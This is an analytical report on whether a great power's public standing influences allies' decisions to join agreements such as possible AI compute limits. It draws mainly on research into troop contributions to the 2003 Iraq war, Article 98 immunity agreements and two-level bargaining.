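# How a great power's public standing shapes allies' participation in international AI agreements

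## What is public standing, and how could it change an ally's decision?

A great power's public standing is how people regard it, abroad and at home. When a great power asks its allies to join an international agreement, its standing may affect their decision. The aid on offer, the threat behind the request, the ally's dependence on the great power, and the terms of the agreement may also affect it. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about how much standing matters to these decisions. The question now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI). The United States has begun to gather partners on AI, for instance in Pax Silica, a grouping on AI supply chains that it launched in December 2025. Any binding limit on the technology would need the consent of many governments at once.

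Nearly all the evidence concerns the United States. This limits how far it applies, because a country with few treaty allies, such as China, may depend on its reputation in other ways.

A great power is a state with enough military and economic weight to shape the choices of governments far outside its region. An ally is a state that has a defence treaty with the great power or relies on it for security under a looser arrangement. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Because compute is physical, an agreement can set limits on it in quantities that an outsider could in principle check.

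### Popularity, reliability and domestic standing

People who speak of a country's reputation may have any of three things in mind, and each could affect an ally differently.

Popularity is the share of a foreign public that views a state, its leader or its foreign policy favourably. Pollsters can measure it, but a single percentage can combine different attitudes. In *The Political Consequences of Anti-Americanism*, Keohane and Katzenstein (2005) distinguish critical opinion from distrust and settled bias. They warn that polls mostly record opinion and cannot easily show whether a hostile answer reflects a disagreement over policy or something more lasting. Critical opinion can harden over time into distrust and then bias.

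Reliability is the belief, among governments or publics, that a state will keep its commitments. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) distinguishes two ways a state can break them. Voluntary defection is when a government reneges out of self-interest, and involuntary defection is when it intends to keep a commitment but someone at home blocks the deal.

Domestic standing is the support a government and its foreign commitments have at home, which affects the odds that the next government will keep them. It also affects how reliable a government is, but allies can rate a leader's sincerity very differently from the leader's power to deliver. In 1985–87, Western governments were trying to coordinate their economic policies. According to Putnam, one obstacle was the German fear that the Reagan administration would be politically unable to carry out any promise to cut the American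 budget deficit, however sincere the president was. Reagan could have been more popular in West Germany or made a more solemn promise without removing that fear.

Domestic standing should matter more the longer an agreement has to last. An ally that joins a single military operation needs to trust the government in office, but one that gives up a line of technology for twenty years has to assess four or five American presidential terms, most of them under presidents it can't yet identify.

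### How much joining costs

Depth of participation is how much an ally gives up by joining. It ranges from signing a non-binding text to accepting limits that others can enforce. The table lists the steps, and its last column gives forms each could take in AI.

| Step | What the ally gives up | Earlier case | Possible form in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Little beyond words | Voting with the United States on a symbolic UN resolution | Signing a statement of principles on AI safety |
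| Nominal membership | Its name, and some diplomatic freedom | Appearing on the list of the 2003 "coalition of the willing" | Joining a supply-chain grouping that has no binding duties |
| Legal or administrative change | Some freedom to legislate, and running costs | Agreeing not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court | Making developers report their largest training runs |
| Material sacrifice | Money, sales or lives | Sending troops to Iraq | Halting sales of chip-making equipment |
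| Enforceable limit | Control over a national choice, with a penalty for breach | Accepting nuclear inspections | A ceiling on compute, with verification |

Verification, in the last row, means checks that let each party to an agreement confirm that the others are complying. The order of the steps is only rough, because how much a country gives up at each step depends on the country. One with no frontier AI developers could accept a ceiling on compute and lose almost nothing, while one that makes chip-making equipment could lose a lot of money from even a sales restriction.

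Membership lists are a poor guide to how much countries participate. In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, an arrangement for stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Officials said that around 60 states, perhaps 66, had joined, but published no list. An outside expert cited by Keohane and Katzenstein counted only 21 active participants. They attribute the gap to an American policy of asking most members for very little so that the effort would look large. The official list for the coalition of the willing ran to 49 members, but the political scientists Goldsmith and Horiuchi point out in *In Search of Soft Power* that many sent no troops and not all had consented to be listed. A study that counts members will therefore tend to find that public standing makes no difference, because governments can join in name while doing little, whatever their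 voters think.

### From foreign opinion to a government's decision

The best-known argument that standing matters comes from Joseph Nye, the American political scientist who coined the term soft power. Soft power means getting what one wants through attraction instead of force or payment, the instruments of hard power. Slaughter (2026), in *Does the Decline of US Soft Power Matter?*, lists Nye's three sources of soft power: a country's culture, where others find it attractive; its political values, when it lives up to them; and its foreign policies, when others think them legitimate. She adds that soft power is at work when a state gets what it wants more easily or more cheaply than it otherwise would, so a state that loses it may still get its way, but with more effort or expense.

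It is less clear how liking American films or the American constitution leads a government to sign a treaty. Slaughter reports one mechanism that Robert Keohane, Nye's long-time collaborator, described. If foreign publics view a state positively, it can more easily persuade their governments that its motives are sincere, and so build coalitions more easily. On this account, popularity helps partly by making the state seem more reliable.

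Goldsmith and Horiuchi objected that Nye's theory, as he had stated it, was close to untestable. Nye had observed that American music and films were more popular in Britain, France and Germany than twenty years earlier, while American policies had less support there, but his theory doesn't settle whether this counts for or against it. They proposed focusing on opinion that bears more directly on the decision. They argued that a minister who is thinking of sending troops or signing a treaty worries about what voters think of current American foreign policy, much more than what they think of American shoes or the Bill of Rights. Culture and values still matter because they shape how people judge each new policy, sometimes to the country's disadvantage. Someone who admires the American commitment to human rights may be angrier about the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay for that reason.

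They then broke the process into six stages, with country A as the state that wants something and country B as the state it wants it from:

1. A tries to get a message to some audience in B.
2. At least one relevant audience in B receives the message.
3. People in B assess what the message means and discuss it among themselves, with politicians and news media adding their own gloss.
4. Views or priorities in B either shift in a politically relevant way or do not.
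5. If the issue is salient for the mass public, or for another pivotal group, the shift alters the domestic costs and benefits of changing policy.
6. If B's decision-makers think the benefits outweigh the costs by enough, B changes what it does.

Suppose the United States asks an ally to cap the capacity of its largest data centres. If only officials and a few specialists ever hear of the request, the process stops early and public opinion does not affect the outcome. The cabinet considers the request's merits and what Washington is offering. If the cap becomes an election issue, voters will judge it partly by what they already think of American foreign policy, and the fifth stage becomes the most important.

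In this account, the effect of public standing therefore depends on salience, meaning how much the public of the joining country notices and cares about the decision. Voters cannot punish a leader for following an unpopular state if they do not know about it. To gauge salience, Goldsmith and Horiuchi counted newspaper articles outside the United States from May to December 2003. The Iraq war drew about ten times as many a month as the International Criminal Court, and usually more than twenty times as many as voting in the UN General Assembly. They simplified by treating each issue as equally salient in every country, though one of their own examples shows that salience can vary. Few publics took much interest in agreements that shielded Americans from the Court, but in Costa Rica, where a local judge had been nominated to the Court, the public strongly opposed such an agreement. A compute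 limit could likewise go unnoticed in one country but make front-page news in another that had just won a large data-centre investment.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

Voters rarely decide on an agreement themselves. Their views influence it through legislatures, parties, ministries and interest groups, and Putnam's article remains the standard account of how that happens. He described each leader as negotiating at two tables at once. At the international table (Level I), negotiators bargain towards a tentative deal. At the domestic table (Level II), each leader has to get that deal approved. Putnam called this approval "ratification", which includes both a formal vote in a parliament and the consent of any agency, union or section of the public whose cooperation the deal needs.

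The central idea is the win-set, the set of international (Level I) agreements that would win the necessary support at home if put to a simple yes or no. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap. Neither side can amend the text at home without reopening the talks abroad, so each domestic audience compares the deal with no deal rather than with the deal it would have liked best. A small win-set makes failure more likely, but it also gives a negotiator leverage, because they can plausibly cite a difficult parliament as a reason to refuse concessions.

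The great power's standing can narrow the ally's win-set, the range of deals that can pass at home. Foreign pressure sometimes helps a deal by strengthening a faction that already wanted the same thing. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus of 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised faster growth, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam found that in each capital a strong minority inside the government already favoured the policy and used the foreign demand to get it through. But pressure can also produce a backlash, which Putnam expected to happen more readily when the domestic audience regards the source of the pressure as an adversary. Publicity can also narrow the win-set, because once an issue becomes political, people join in who have little to lose if the talks fail. This is consistent with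 the salience argument from research on public opinion.

Turkey in 2003 is the standard example of a legislature refusing to help a great power. According to Goldsmith and Horiuchi, leaders in both Turkey and Bulgaria had strong strategic reasons to help the United States in Iraq and said publicly that they wanted to. Bulgaria's leaders did so, but Turkey's cabinet lost a parliamentary vote that public opinion heavily influenced. In a September 2002 poll, similar shares of Bulgarians (15 percent) and Turks (14 percent) thought American foreign policy had a positive effect on their own country, but 28 percent of Bulgarians and 66 percent of Turks thought the effect was negative. Two countries are weak evidence, and these two differ in many other ways, but the figures suggest that a leader may be able to help a great power the public doesn't admire, as long as active hostility stays low.

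Allies also consider whether a great power can get an agreement approved at home. In the United States, treaties need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. Putnam thought that the American separation of powers strengthens American negotiators but also makes other governments warier of dealing with them. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed with allies to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress did not ratify the change. A 1974 trade law then guaranteed that Congress would vote yes or no on future trade deals as a whole, partly to reassure trading partners. A state can therefore reduce some doubts about whether it will keep its commitments by changing its procedures, even if foreign opinion of it does not improve.

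An ally that is unsure the other side will ratify a deal also values the deal less, so it will ask for larger side payments (aid, market access, technology or some other benefit in return for joining). It even has a reason to exaggerate its doubts to get them. Bonn is again an example of the opposite, where the allies had little doubt. Carter's energy programme was stuck in Congress, but his negotiators worked hard to convince the others that he could deliver the limited promise he was making. The Germans and Japanese enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before he acted on oil prices, and they had written no safeguards into the text in case he did not. He eventually acted by using powers he already held.

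### An illustrative rule for joining

None of these authors offers a formula for the ally's choice. The rule below is this report's own illustration. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has estimated it from data. An ally joins if

**pB + T − C − sD > 0**

Here p is the chance that the leading state keeps its side of the agreement, and B is the benefit to the ally if it does. T stands for side payments, or for penalties that the ally avoids by joining. C is the cost of compliance, which rises with depth. D is the domestic political cost of following an unpopular leader, and s is salience, from 0 (nobody notices) to 1 (everybody does). Reliability and domestic standing both enter through p, and popularity enters through D. Take B = 10, C = 4 and D = 5 throughout:

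| Situation | p | s | T | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted leader, obscure issue | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 9 + 0 − 4 − 0.5 = 4.5 | Join |
| Doubted leader, obscure issue | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 6 + 0 − 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 | Join |
| Doubted leader, prominent issue | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 6 + 0 − 4 − 4 = −2 | Refuse |
| The same, with a side payment | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 | 6 + 3 − 4 − 4 = 1 | Join |

In the obscure case, the ally joins even though it doubts the leader and its voters dislike the leader, because little of that dislike affects the cabinet. In the prominent case, it refuses the same offer from the same leader. A payment of 3 would reverse the refusal. Restoring trust would too, since the prominent case also comes to 1 with p back at 0.9 and no payment. In this example, a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.6 costs the leading state exactly 3 units of side payment, which illustrates Putnam's point about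 doubt and its price.

Setting the sum to zero gives the lowest p at which joining is worthwhile, (C + sD − T)/B. This threshold is 0.45 on the obscure issue with no payment and 0.8 on the prominent issue. Deeper participation also raises it. If the burden of compliance, C, rises from 4 to 7, the threshold on the obscure issue rises from 0.45 to 0.75, unless the benefit grows too. A loss of standing should therefore do the most damage to deep agreements on prominent issues.

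The value of p can be low even when the ally trusts the people it is dealing with. Suppose the ally thinks the present government has a 0.9 chance of keeping its word and that, if it does, the next one has a two-in-three chance of doing the same. The chance that the promise survives both is then 0.6. D can also be negative. When voters are attracted to the leading state, in Nye's sense, following it can win a government support, and salience then helps the agreement.

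The rule's largest gap is probably that it has no term for other allies' choices. A restriction on chip sales is worth little if a rival supplier stays out, so B may depend on how many others join, and each government may wait to see what the rest do. The rule also leaves out bargaining, in which T and C change until someone concedes. It treats the decision as a single yes or no, but an ally can also hedge by staying in the partnership while building alternatives in case it fails. Finally, the rule assumes that if the leading state defects, the ally loses only its compliance cost. An ally that depends on foreign chips or protection could lose far more.

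The terms also affect one another. A threat raises T, since joining avoids the penalty, but it may also raise D, because voters resent the threat. Slaughter runs into this difficulty when interpreting the recent fall in European opinion of the United States. President Trump has imposed tariffs on allies and threatened to take territory from them by force. Those are acts of hard power, so the fall may reflect fear or anger at coercion as much as fading attraction. A researcher who sees an unpopular America and a reluctant ally cannot easily tell whether coercion or lost attraction made the ally reluctant.

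Whether lost standing matters also depends on what a government wants coalitions for. Slaughter notes that the current National Security Strategy drops several aims for which earlier presidents needed willing allies, such as joint support for democracy. It keeps at least the aim of American dominance in AI and other future technologies and in the standards that shape them, and those standards need others to adopt them. In his last article, *The Future of American Soft Power*, Nye (2025) judged that rebuilding lost trust would be possible but difficult. Walt (2026), in *The End of America's Soft Power*, holds that the United States has given up on one of its core international strengths. Both assume that this strength was real, which not everyone accepts.

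### The view that interests and power decide

The rival account is that governments join agreements that serve their interests, or that a stronger state can make them join, and cite public opinion afterwards when it suits them. In terms of the rule, B, C and T almost entirely determine the decision, and sD is close to zero. Keohane and Katzenstein looked for direct, short-term damage to American policy from anti-American opinion after 2001 and were surprised by how little hard evidence they found.

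Their strongest example is Afghanistan. Anti-American feeling rose sharply in late 2002, just as NATO, the American-led military alliance, was planning its first deployment outside its own region in response to American demands. Germany, Canada and Turkey fiercely opposed the coming war in Iraq, but they agreed that NATO should take command of the peacekeeping force in Afghanistan, and all 26 members contributed to it. Port security is another example. Congress passed a law that allowed the United States to turn away ships that had called at ports without new counter-terrorism measures. The International Maritime Organization adopted a matching code in December 2002, and within eighteen months it reported that 86 percent of ships and 69 percent of ports met the requirements. Governments hurried to comply even though the measures were costly and intrusive. In an essay for the Hoover Institution,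 the same two scholars wrote that it is hard to identify big problems for American foreign policy that anti-Americanism itself, rather than American policy, had created.

These cases are good evidence that a government can cooperate closely with a state its voters dislike, but weaker evidence that dislike never matters. Keohane and Katzenstein say German voters saw an effective campaign against terrorism and the rebuilding of Afghanistan as very much in their own interest. Cooperating therefore carried little political risk for their government. Port rules are very obscure, and the penalty for ignoring them was severe. Keohane and Katzenstein allow that opinion may have mattered where an issue was prominent and the public opposed the policy itself. Their examples are the Turkish vote of March 2003 and the German election campaign of 2002, in which Chancellor Schröder ruled out joining an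 invasion of Iraq even if the UN Security Council approved it.

Politicians have every reason to use public opinion as an excuse. Katzenstein told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that anti-Americanism is "political currency", which politicians use to gain or keep power, often with the United States as an incidental target. Putnam's negotiators do something similar when they understate what their parliaments would accept. So a minister's claim that voters would never stand for an agreement is weak evidence by itself. Opinion is hard to dismiss as an excuse in the Turkish case, since the cabinet had wanted to help and lost. Schröder's case is more ambiguous. He may well have used opinion for his own ends, but a chancellor who has won an election on a promise to stay out would suffer politically for going in, so opinion then constrains him even if he first used it as an excuse.

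Opposition to a war can also lead people to dislike the state waging it. Opinion of that state and refusal to help it would then go together without either causing the other. A fair test would measure opinion before the decision, compare many countries, and allow for trade, aid and alliance ties. Goldsmith and Horiuchi tried this for 2003 and reported that opinion had a large effect on troop contributions to Iraq and small effects on two less prominent issues.

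## Did opinion of the United States decide who sent troops to Iraq?

Goldsmith and Horiuchi compared public opinion of American foreign policy in 58 countries with what those countries' governments did in 2003. They measured opinion with three rounds of surveys by Gallup International, a network of polling firms, held in the summer of 2002, in January 2003, and from mid-April to early May 2003, just after the invasion. Interviewers asked whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on the respondent's country. Each country's score was the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones, averaged over the rounds that covered it. France and Vietnam had the lowest scores, −0.56, meaning that negative answers exceeded positive ones by 56 percentage points. Albania had the highest, 0.785, a few years after an American-led campaign had defended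 ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. In 40 of the 58 countries, more people thought American policy harmful than helpful.

They compared these scores with three decisions that differed greatly in prominence. The most prominent was whether to send troops to Iraq, which 22 of the 58 governments had done by the end of 2003. The second was whether to sign an agreement shielding Americans from the International Criminal Court, and twelve governments had one in force by the same date. The third was how often a country voted with the United States on fourteen General Assembly resolutions that the State Department had listed as important, including ones on the Cuban embargo, Palestinian rights and human cloning.

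The agreements on the Court are usually called Article 98 agreements, after a clause in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the Court and came into force in July 2002. The clause bars the Court from asking a state to surrender a suspect if the surrender would break an agreement requiring the consent of the country that sent the suspect there. The Bush administration, which opposed the Court, sought such agreements by asking members and non-members alike to promise not to surrender Americans without American consent. The State Department said that Americans on peacekeeping and humanitarian missions in more than 100 countries needed protection from politically motivated prosecutions. Governments that hesitated could face intense pressure, including threats to cut their military aid. Between May and December 2003, 54 agreements came into force.

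### What the regressions found

The simplest comparison splits the 58 countries in half by public opinion of the United States. Of the 29 with less favourable opinion, 21 percent sent troops, compared with 55 percent of the other 29.

Countries with friendly publics tend to differ in other ways from those with hostile ones, however, so Goldsmith and Horiuchi added eleven controls. Four recorded whether a country had troops in Afghanistan in 2002, belonged to the Court, belonged to NATO, or was in western Europe. The other seven measured how closely its alliances matched those of the United States, the military aid and economic aid it received from the United States, its trade with the United States, its income per head, its level of democracy, and the Muslim share of its population. For the two yes-or-no decisions, they used probit regression, which estimates how the probability of a "yes"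 changes with each factor while the others stay fixed. For UN votes, they used ordinary linear regression. They then took a hypothetical country that was average on every control and raised its opinion score from one standard deviation below the mean (−0.41) to one above it (0.12).

| Decision in 2003 | 29 less favourable publics | 29 more favourable publics | Modelled, opinion at −0.41 | Modelled, opinion at 0.12 |
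|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent troops to Iraq | 21% | 55% | 0.2% | 64.1% |
| Immunity agreement in force | 10% | 31% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| UN votes that matched the American vote | 52% | 51% | 47.5% | 55.8% |

With the controls in place, all three effects were statistically significant. The effect on UN voting was about one extra vote in fourteen. The effect on troops was much larger, with the chance of sending them rising from almost zero to nearly two in three.

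That last result compares two publics with very different opinions, roughly as far apart as those of the Netherlands (−0.40), which sent troops, and Croatia (0.12), which did not. The size of the effect depends heavily on the controls. The published coefficients of a simpler model without controls imply that the same shift in opinion raises the chance of sending troops from about 20 to 57 percent. That effect is still large, but not much more than half the size of the one with controls.

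Controlling for other differences between countries may have revealed an effect that those differences had partly hidden. But twelve explanatory factors are a lot for a sample with only 22 troop-sending countries, and such a model can produce extreme estimates. One sign of this problem is that, in the full model, having alliances like those of the United States made a country less likely to send troops, while belonging to NATO made it more likely. The two factors overlap so much that the model probably cannot separate their effects. The direction of the opinion effect is therefore more reliable than the figure of 64 percent.

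The comparison of the three decisions, which is the evidence for salience, has a similar weakness. Without controls, the same shift in opinion raises the chance of an immunity agreement from about 7 to 35 percent, which is not far short of the effect on troops. With controls, the modelled country has almost no chance of signing, and in a probit model even a strong influence moves a probability that low by only a few points. The rise is from 0.8 to 5.6 percent, which is still a sevenfold increase. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's later checks provide better evidence for salience. When they left out the post-invasion survey, the effect on troops shrank but stayed statistically significant, while the effect on immunity agreements was no longer significant.

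### Allies in similar positions

To find out whether ministers worried about voters, which a regression cannot show, Goldsmith and Horiuchi compared countries whose leaders had similar reasons to help the United States, such as Turkey and Bulgaria. The Turkish public was far more hostile to American policy, while most Bulgarians expressed no clear view. Bulgaria's leaders hoped taking part would win American support for joining NATO, and in February 2003 their parliament approved participation by 165 votes to none, with 48 abstentions from the Socialist Party.

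Turkish members of parliament were receiving hundreds of text messages a day telling them to say no to war. On 1 March 2003, 264 of them voted to let American forces attack Iraq from Turkish territory and 250 voted against, but 19 abstentions left the motion just short of the majority it needed. With a margin that small, almost any influence could have been decisive. Keohane and Katzenstein list several besides dislike of the United States: divisions in the governing party, the army's failure to back the motion openly, sympathy for fellow Muslims, and fear that the war would lead to an independent Kurdistan.

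In October 2003, under a new prime minister, the Turkish parliament voted to offer troops for Iraq. A strong majority of Turks still opposed involvement, though less intensely than before. Iraq turned the offer down, so Turkey counts in the data as a country that sent no troops, even though its parliament had agreed to send some.

The timing of changes in Turkish opinion of the United States also suggests that the war was driving them. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that 30 percent of Turks had a favourable view of the United States in 2002, 12 percent in 2003, and 30 percent again by March 2004.

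Canada, Britain and Australia are a closer match. All three were old allies that had sent troops to Afghanistan and seriously considered sending them to Iraq. The Gallup International survey of January 2003 found these views of American foreign policy:

| Country | Positive effect | Negative effect | Difference | Sent troops in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 30% | 42% | −12 | Yes |
| Australia | 31% | 51% | −20 | Yes |
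| Canada | 22% | 53% | −31 | No |

The order fits the theory, but British and Australian voters also judged American policy more harmful than helpful, and their governments still went to war. In all, 12 of the 22 governments that sent troops had publics that leaned negative. Goldsmith and Horiuchi claimed only that a less hostile public makes cooperation more likely, not that a leader needs a friendly majority.

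The national figures may also hide opinion in a province whose votes a prime minister needs, as in Canada. Almost the same share of Canadians and Australians thought American policy harmful, and Canada's defence minister had twice said on national television that Canadian troops might take part. Brendon O'Connor and Srdjan Vucetic, whose comparison of the two countries Goldsmith and Horiuchi cite, concluded that low support for the war, above all in Quebec, was crucial to Prime Minister Chrétien's decision to stay out. The Australian government thought it could survive the opposition it faced.

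Germany provides some evidence that opinion constrained more than one party. Edmund Stoiber, Chancellor Schröder's conservative opponent in 2002, accused him of isolating Germany by ruling out a role in Iraq. But Keohane and Katzenstein cite reports that, a few days before the election, Stoiber said he might bar American forces from using German bases for an attack without UN support.

The pattern also appears among the twelve western European NATO members in the data, which have broadly similar security interests. The five with the least hostile publics (Denmark, Italy, Britain, Portugal and Iceland) all sent troops. Of the other seven, only the Netherlands, Spain and Norway did.

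### Why Keohane and Katzenstein found so little

Keohane and Katzenstein had earlier studied the same war and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the US Senate's list of the "coalition of the willing" with a 2002 Pew survey that asked people whether they had a favourable view of the United States. Among 31 democracies, the median share of the public with a favourable view was 72 percent for coalition members and 63 percent for non-members. They called this a slight relationship at most.

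They thought it especially unimpressive because opposition to American policy on Iraq could itself have lowered opinion of the United States, which should have made a link easier to find. The gap was far wider among the nine non-democracies, 74 percent against 30, but they disregarded it because such countries have no regular way for public opinion to shape policy.

Goldsmith and Horiuchi attributed the disagreement to the coalition list, which mixed nominal supporters with countries that sent troops. The published figures allow a rough check, using the 21 democracies that appear in both studies. Of these, only Turkey and Japan were on the list without having sent troops in 2003. Sorting the 21 countries by troops instead of list membership raises the gap in average favourability from about 5 points to 12, but most of that increase comes from moving Turkey. The gap in medians hardly changes,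 from 11 points to 12.5. The list did mix the two kinds of country, but this explains only part of the disagreement.

The survey question probably explains more. In Pew's 2002 survey, 72 percent of the public in both Canada and Bulgaria viewed the United States favourably. But Canadians answered the foreign policy question much more negatively (−0.29) than Bulgarians (−0.12), and of the two, only Bulgaria sent troops. A study that measures only general liking for the United States misses that difference.

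Keohane and Katzenstein also found that governments with hostile publics helped in less visible ways. In October 2003 donors pledged $13.5 billion to rebuild Iraq. They included Spain, Italy, Belgium, Greece and Turkey, where anti-Americanism was high. In November 2004 a group of creditor governments, including France, Germany and Russia, agreed to cancel about 80 percent of the debt Iraq owed them. These were real sacrifices of money, though not of lives, and they attracted much less attention than sending troops. Governments may also have judged that a stable Iraq was in their own interest, even if they thought the invasion was a mistake.

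The immunity agreements were their clearest example of opinion failing to matter, and for this they relied on the political scientist Judith Kelley. She saw the American campaign as close to a natural experiment because the United States had asked almost every country for the same promise within a short time, and states had not expected the request when they decided whether to join the Court. Kelley (2007) reports in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* that some states gave in to American power and to threats of military sanctions. But many that refused cited the moral value of the Court, and those with a strong domestic rule of law stressed that they had to honour their existing commitment.

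Keohane and Katzenstein give figures from an earlier version of her study. None of the 27 Court members with a strong rule of law signed an immunity agreement, compared with 21 of the 44 members with a weaker rule of law and 26 of the 33 non-members. In this case, an ally's habit of keeping its commitments was a reason to refuse the United States.

Kelley also tested the effect of opinion for them, using the 36 countries with suitable data. Among members of the Court, an average of 73 percent of the public viewed the United States favourably in countries that signed, compared with 62 percent in countries that refused. But the signers were also less democratic, and the link between opinion and signing was not statistically significant in any version of the analysis. Keohane and Katzenstein concluded that opinion had a negligible effect on these agreements. That conclusion is a little too strong,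 because only seven of the signers had polling data and the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

Goldsmith and Horiuchi replied that Kelley's test was narrower than theirs because it covered only states that had already joined the Court. But their own estimate for immunity agreements was small and did not hold in all of their checks, so the two sides disagree little on this issue. The individual cases also suggest that opinion was at most one influence among several. Macedonia signed under threat of losing military aid, but its governing coalition also included ethnic Albanians, who strongly supported the United States. Croatia refused, partly because its people were keener on the European Union, which opposed the agreements, than on NATO. Botswana signed despite protests from newspapers and opposition parties. Australia sent troops to Iraq but refused to sign, apparently for legal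 reasons.

### Shared interests and other explanations

The troop result is harder to dismiss, but opinion may not have caused it. Governments often try to persuade voters before announcing an unpopular decision, so a leader who already intended to send troops might have improved opinion of American policy beforehand. Britain, Australia and Poland had also joined the war before the post-invasion survey took place. Leaving out that survey solves this timing problem, but only partly addresses the possibility that leaders had already influenced opinion.

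To deal more fully with the possibility that the outcome influenced opinion, Goldsmith and Horiuchi used an instrumental variable, a method for isolating the part of a supposed cause that the outcome could not have influenced. They used Pew's 2002 questions about the United States and the American people to predict each public's view of American foreign policy. The predicted part of opinion was linked to sending troops at the 5 percent significance level, but the effects on immunity agreements and UN votes disappeared.

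Only 25 countries had the data for this test, and the authors advise caution. The method also assumes that how much a public likes America affects troop decisions only through that public's views on American foreign policy. That is doubtful where security concerns give a country reasons both to like America and to fight alongside it. Poles who feared Russia, for instance, had reason to value the United States as a protector, and their government had the same reason to help it in Iraq.

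In some countries, the wish to join NATO could have made the public friendlier to American policy and also given leaders a reason to send troops. Nine of the 22 countries that sent troops were formerly communist states in eastern Europe or the Caucasus, and all of them except Poland were still outside NATO and wanted to join. The NATO control recorded only membership in 2002, so it did not account for whether a country wanted to join.

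Without the thirteen formerly communist countries in that region, the share of countries sending troops falls from 55 to 40 percent in the more favourable half and from 21 to 20 percent in the less favourable half. The remaining gap could easily be due to chance, since only 13 of the 45 countries left sent troops. The western European members of NATO are therefore important to the argument, because the pattern also holds among them.

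Goldsmith and Horiuchi found no sign that opinion mattered more in democracies, as it should have if leaders were acting out of fear of their voters. They warn, however, that the sample was too small to settle the point. Rulers who don't face free elections may still respond to opinion because they fear unrest. But if shared interests explained both opinion and policy, one would also expect the effect to be just as strong where voters cannot remove the government.

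The number of countries is harder to increase. Gallup International chose which countries to survey, and it covered only 58, little more than a quarter of the world's total. Goldsmith and Horiuchi extended the analysis to 189 countries by estimating the missing opinion scores statistically, and the effects remained significant. But this was a weaker test than new surveys would have been, because the opinion scores for about 130 of those countries were estimates.

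The measure of participation is also crude. It counts a government that sent a token force the same as one that helped to invade, so Britain and Iceland, which has no army, both count as having sent troops. This is a milder version of the fault that Goldsmith and Horiuchi found in the coalition list. Because their result is only about whether governments sent anyone at all, it cannot show whether better opinion brought larger or more dangerous deployments.

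All these studies may also miss some of the damage from poor standing. Keohane and Katzenstein point out that governments often avoid making requests they expect to be refused, which leaves no refusal to count. Some observers told them that American officials had become more reluctant to make general requests from the 1990s, especially after most allies ignored American pleas over the treaty banning land mines. Keohane and Katzenstein doubted that anti-Americanism explained the change, however, because most foreign publics still viewed the United States favourably as late as 2002.

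### After the troops arrived

Goldsmith and Horiuchi stopped their count at the end of 2003. They thought that later decisions to send troops, such as Japan's, would reflect how the occupation was going, and governments began to withdraw troops in February 2004. The cut-off affects how some countries are classified. Spain had one of the more hostile publics in the sample (−0.37), but its conservative government had sent troops by then, so it counts against the theory.

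On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Three days later the Socialists, who had promised to bring the troops home unless the United Nations took charge in Iraq, won the general election. The new prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, ordered the withdrawal in April. Iraq was not the only issue, because many voters were angry that the outgoing government had blamed Basque separatists for the attack. But Spain's deployment ended within weeks of the change of government. A leader can override public opinion for a while, but the decision does not bind the opposition if it wins power, so a long agreement has to survive elections in the joining countries as well as in the United States.

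Favourable opinion did not guarantee lasting support either. The Philippine public had the third most favourable opinion of the United States in the sample (0.37), yet the government withdrew its small contingent in July 2004 to save a Filipino lorry driver whom kidnappers in Iraq had threatened to kill.

Research on other decisions has produced mixed results. In a book on pro- and anti-American opinion, Datta concludes, against Keohane and Katzenstein, that anti-Americanism substantially affects American security and economic and political interests. Lawniczak (2021), in *Does U.S. Soft Power Translate into Foreign Countries' Support*, examined why France and Germany supported the American-led interventions in Kosovo in 1999 and against the Islamic State group in 2014. He found no sign in their policymakers' public statements that American soft power explained either choice. Each country's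 idea of its own identity best explained its decision on Kosovo. In 2014, concerns about the balance of power drove France's decision, and a mixture of those concerns and identity drove Germany's. Public statements are an imperfect guide, since ministers have little reason to admit that a foreign power's appeal influenced a decision to use force. Both governments also supported both interventions, so these cases cannot show whether poor opinion of the United States would have made them refuse.

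Goldsmith and Horiuchi's modelled jump from 0.2 to 64.1 percent required a 53-point shift in the balance of opinion, which is much larger than two shifts estimated for 2021. Myrick and Marble (2026), in *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, compared survey answers in 24 countries from just before and just after the fall of Kabul in August 2021. They estimate that the chaotic American withdrawal lowered approval of US leadership by about 5 percentage points, and that the change of president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden earlier that year had raised it by about 12. Even if everyone who changed their mind moved all the way from one side to the other, the balance of opinion would have shifted by about 10 points in the first case and 24 in the second. The comparison is rough because the survey questions differ, but it suggests that a single event or a new president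 would usually change an ally's decision only if the decision was already close, as it was in the Turkish parliament.

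## What else brings allies in or keeps them out?

If a change in opinion tips only close decisions, other influences must settle most decisions, and money is the most obvious of these. The United States offered payments or other rewards to states that fought alongside it in Korea, Vietnam, Kuwait, Somalia and Iraq, and to several that served with NATO in Kosovo and Afghanistan. In *Buying Allies*, the political scientist Marina Henke (2019) used American archives and interviews with officials to work out who paid, who received the money and what each side wanted.

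### How governments pay for allies

Henke calls the state that cares most about a military operation the "pivotal state". This state recruits the other members and covers most of the payments. Deployment subsidies pay for costs that the operation creates, such as transport, equipment, training and soldiers' allowances. Political side deals are rewards unrelated to those costs, such as debt relief, a trade concession or an end to sanctions.

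The bargaining often starts when the pivotal state's officials plan the operation and decide how many troops and what political backing they need, and which governments they could hardly do without. Then they look for something each of those governments wants. Henke (2017), in *The Politics of Diplomacy*, argued that the full range of ties between the United States and a country helps with this search, because officials who already deal with each other on many subjects learn what the other government would accept. The offer may have to satisfy an entire cabinet, or only one party or minister with the power to block the decision.

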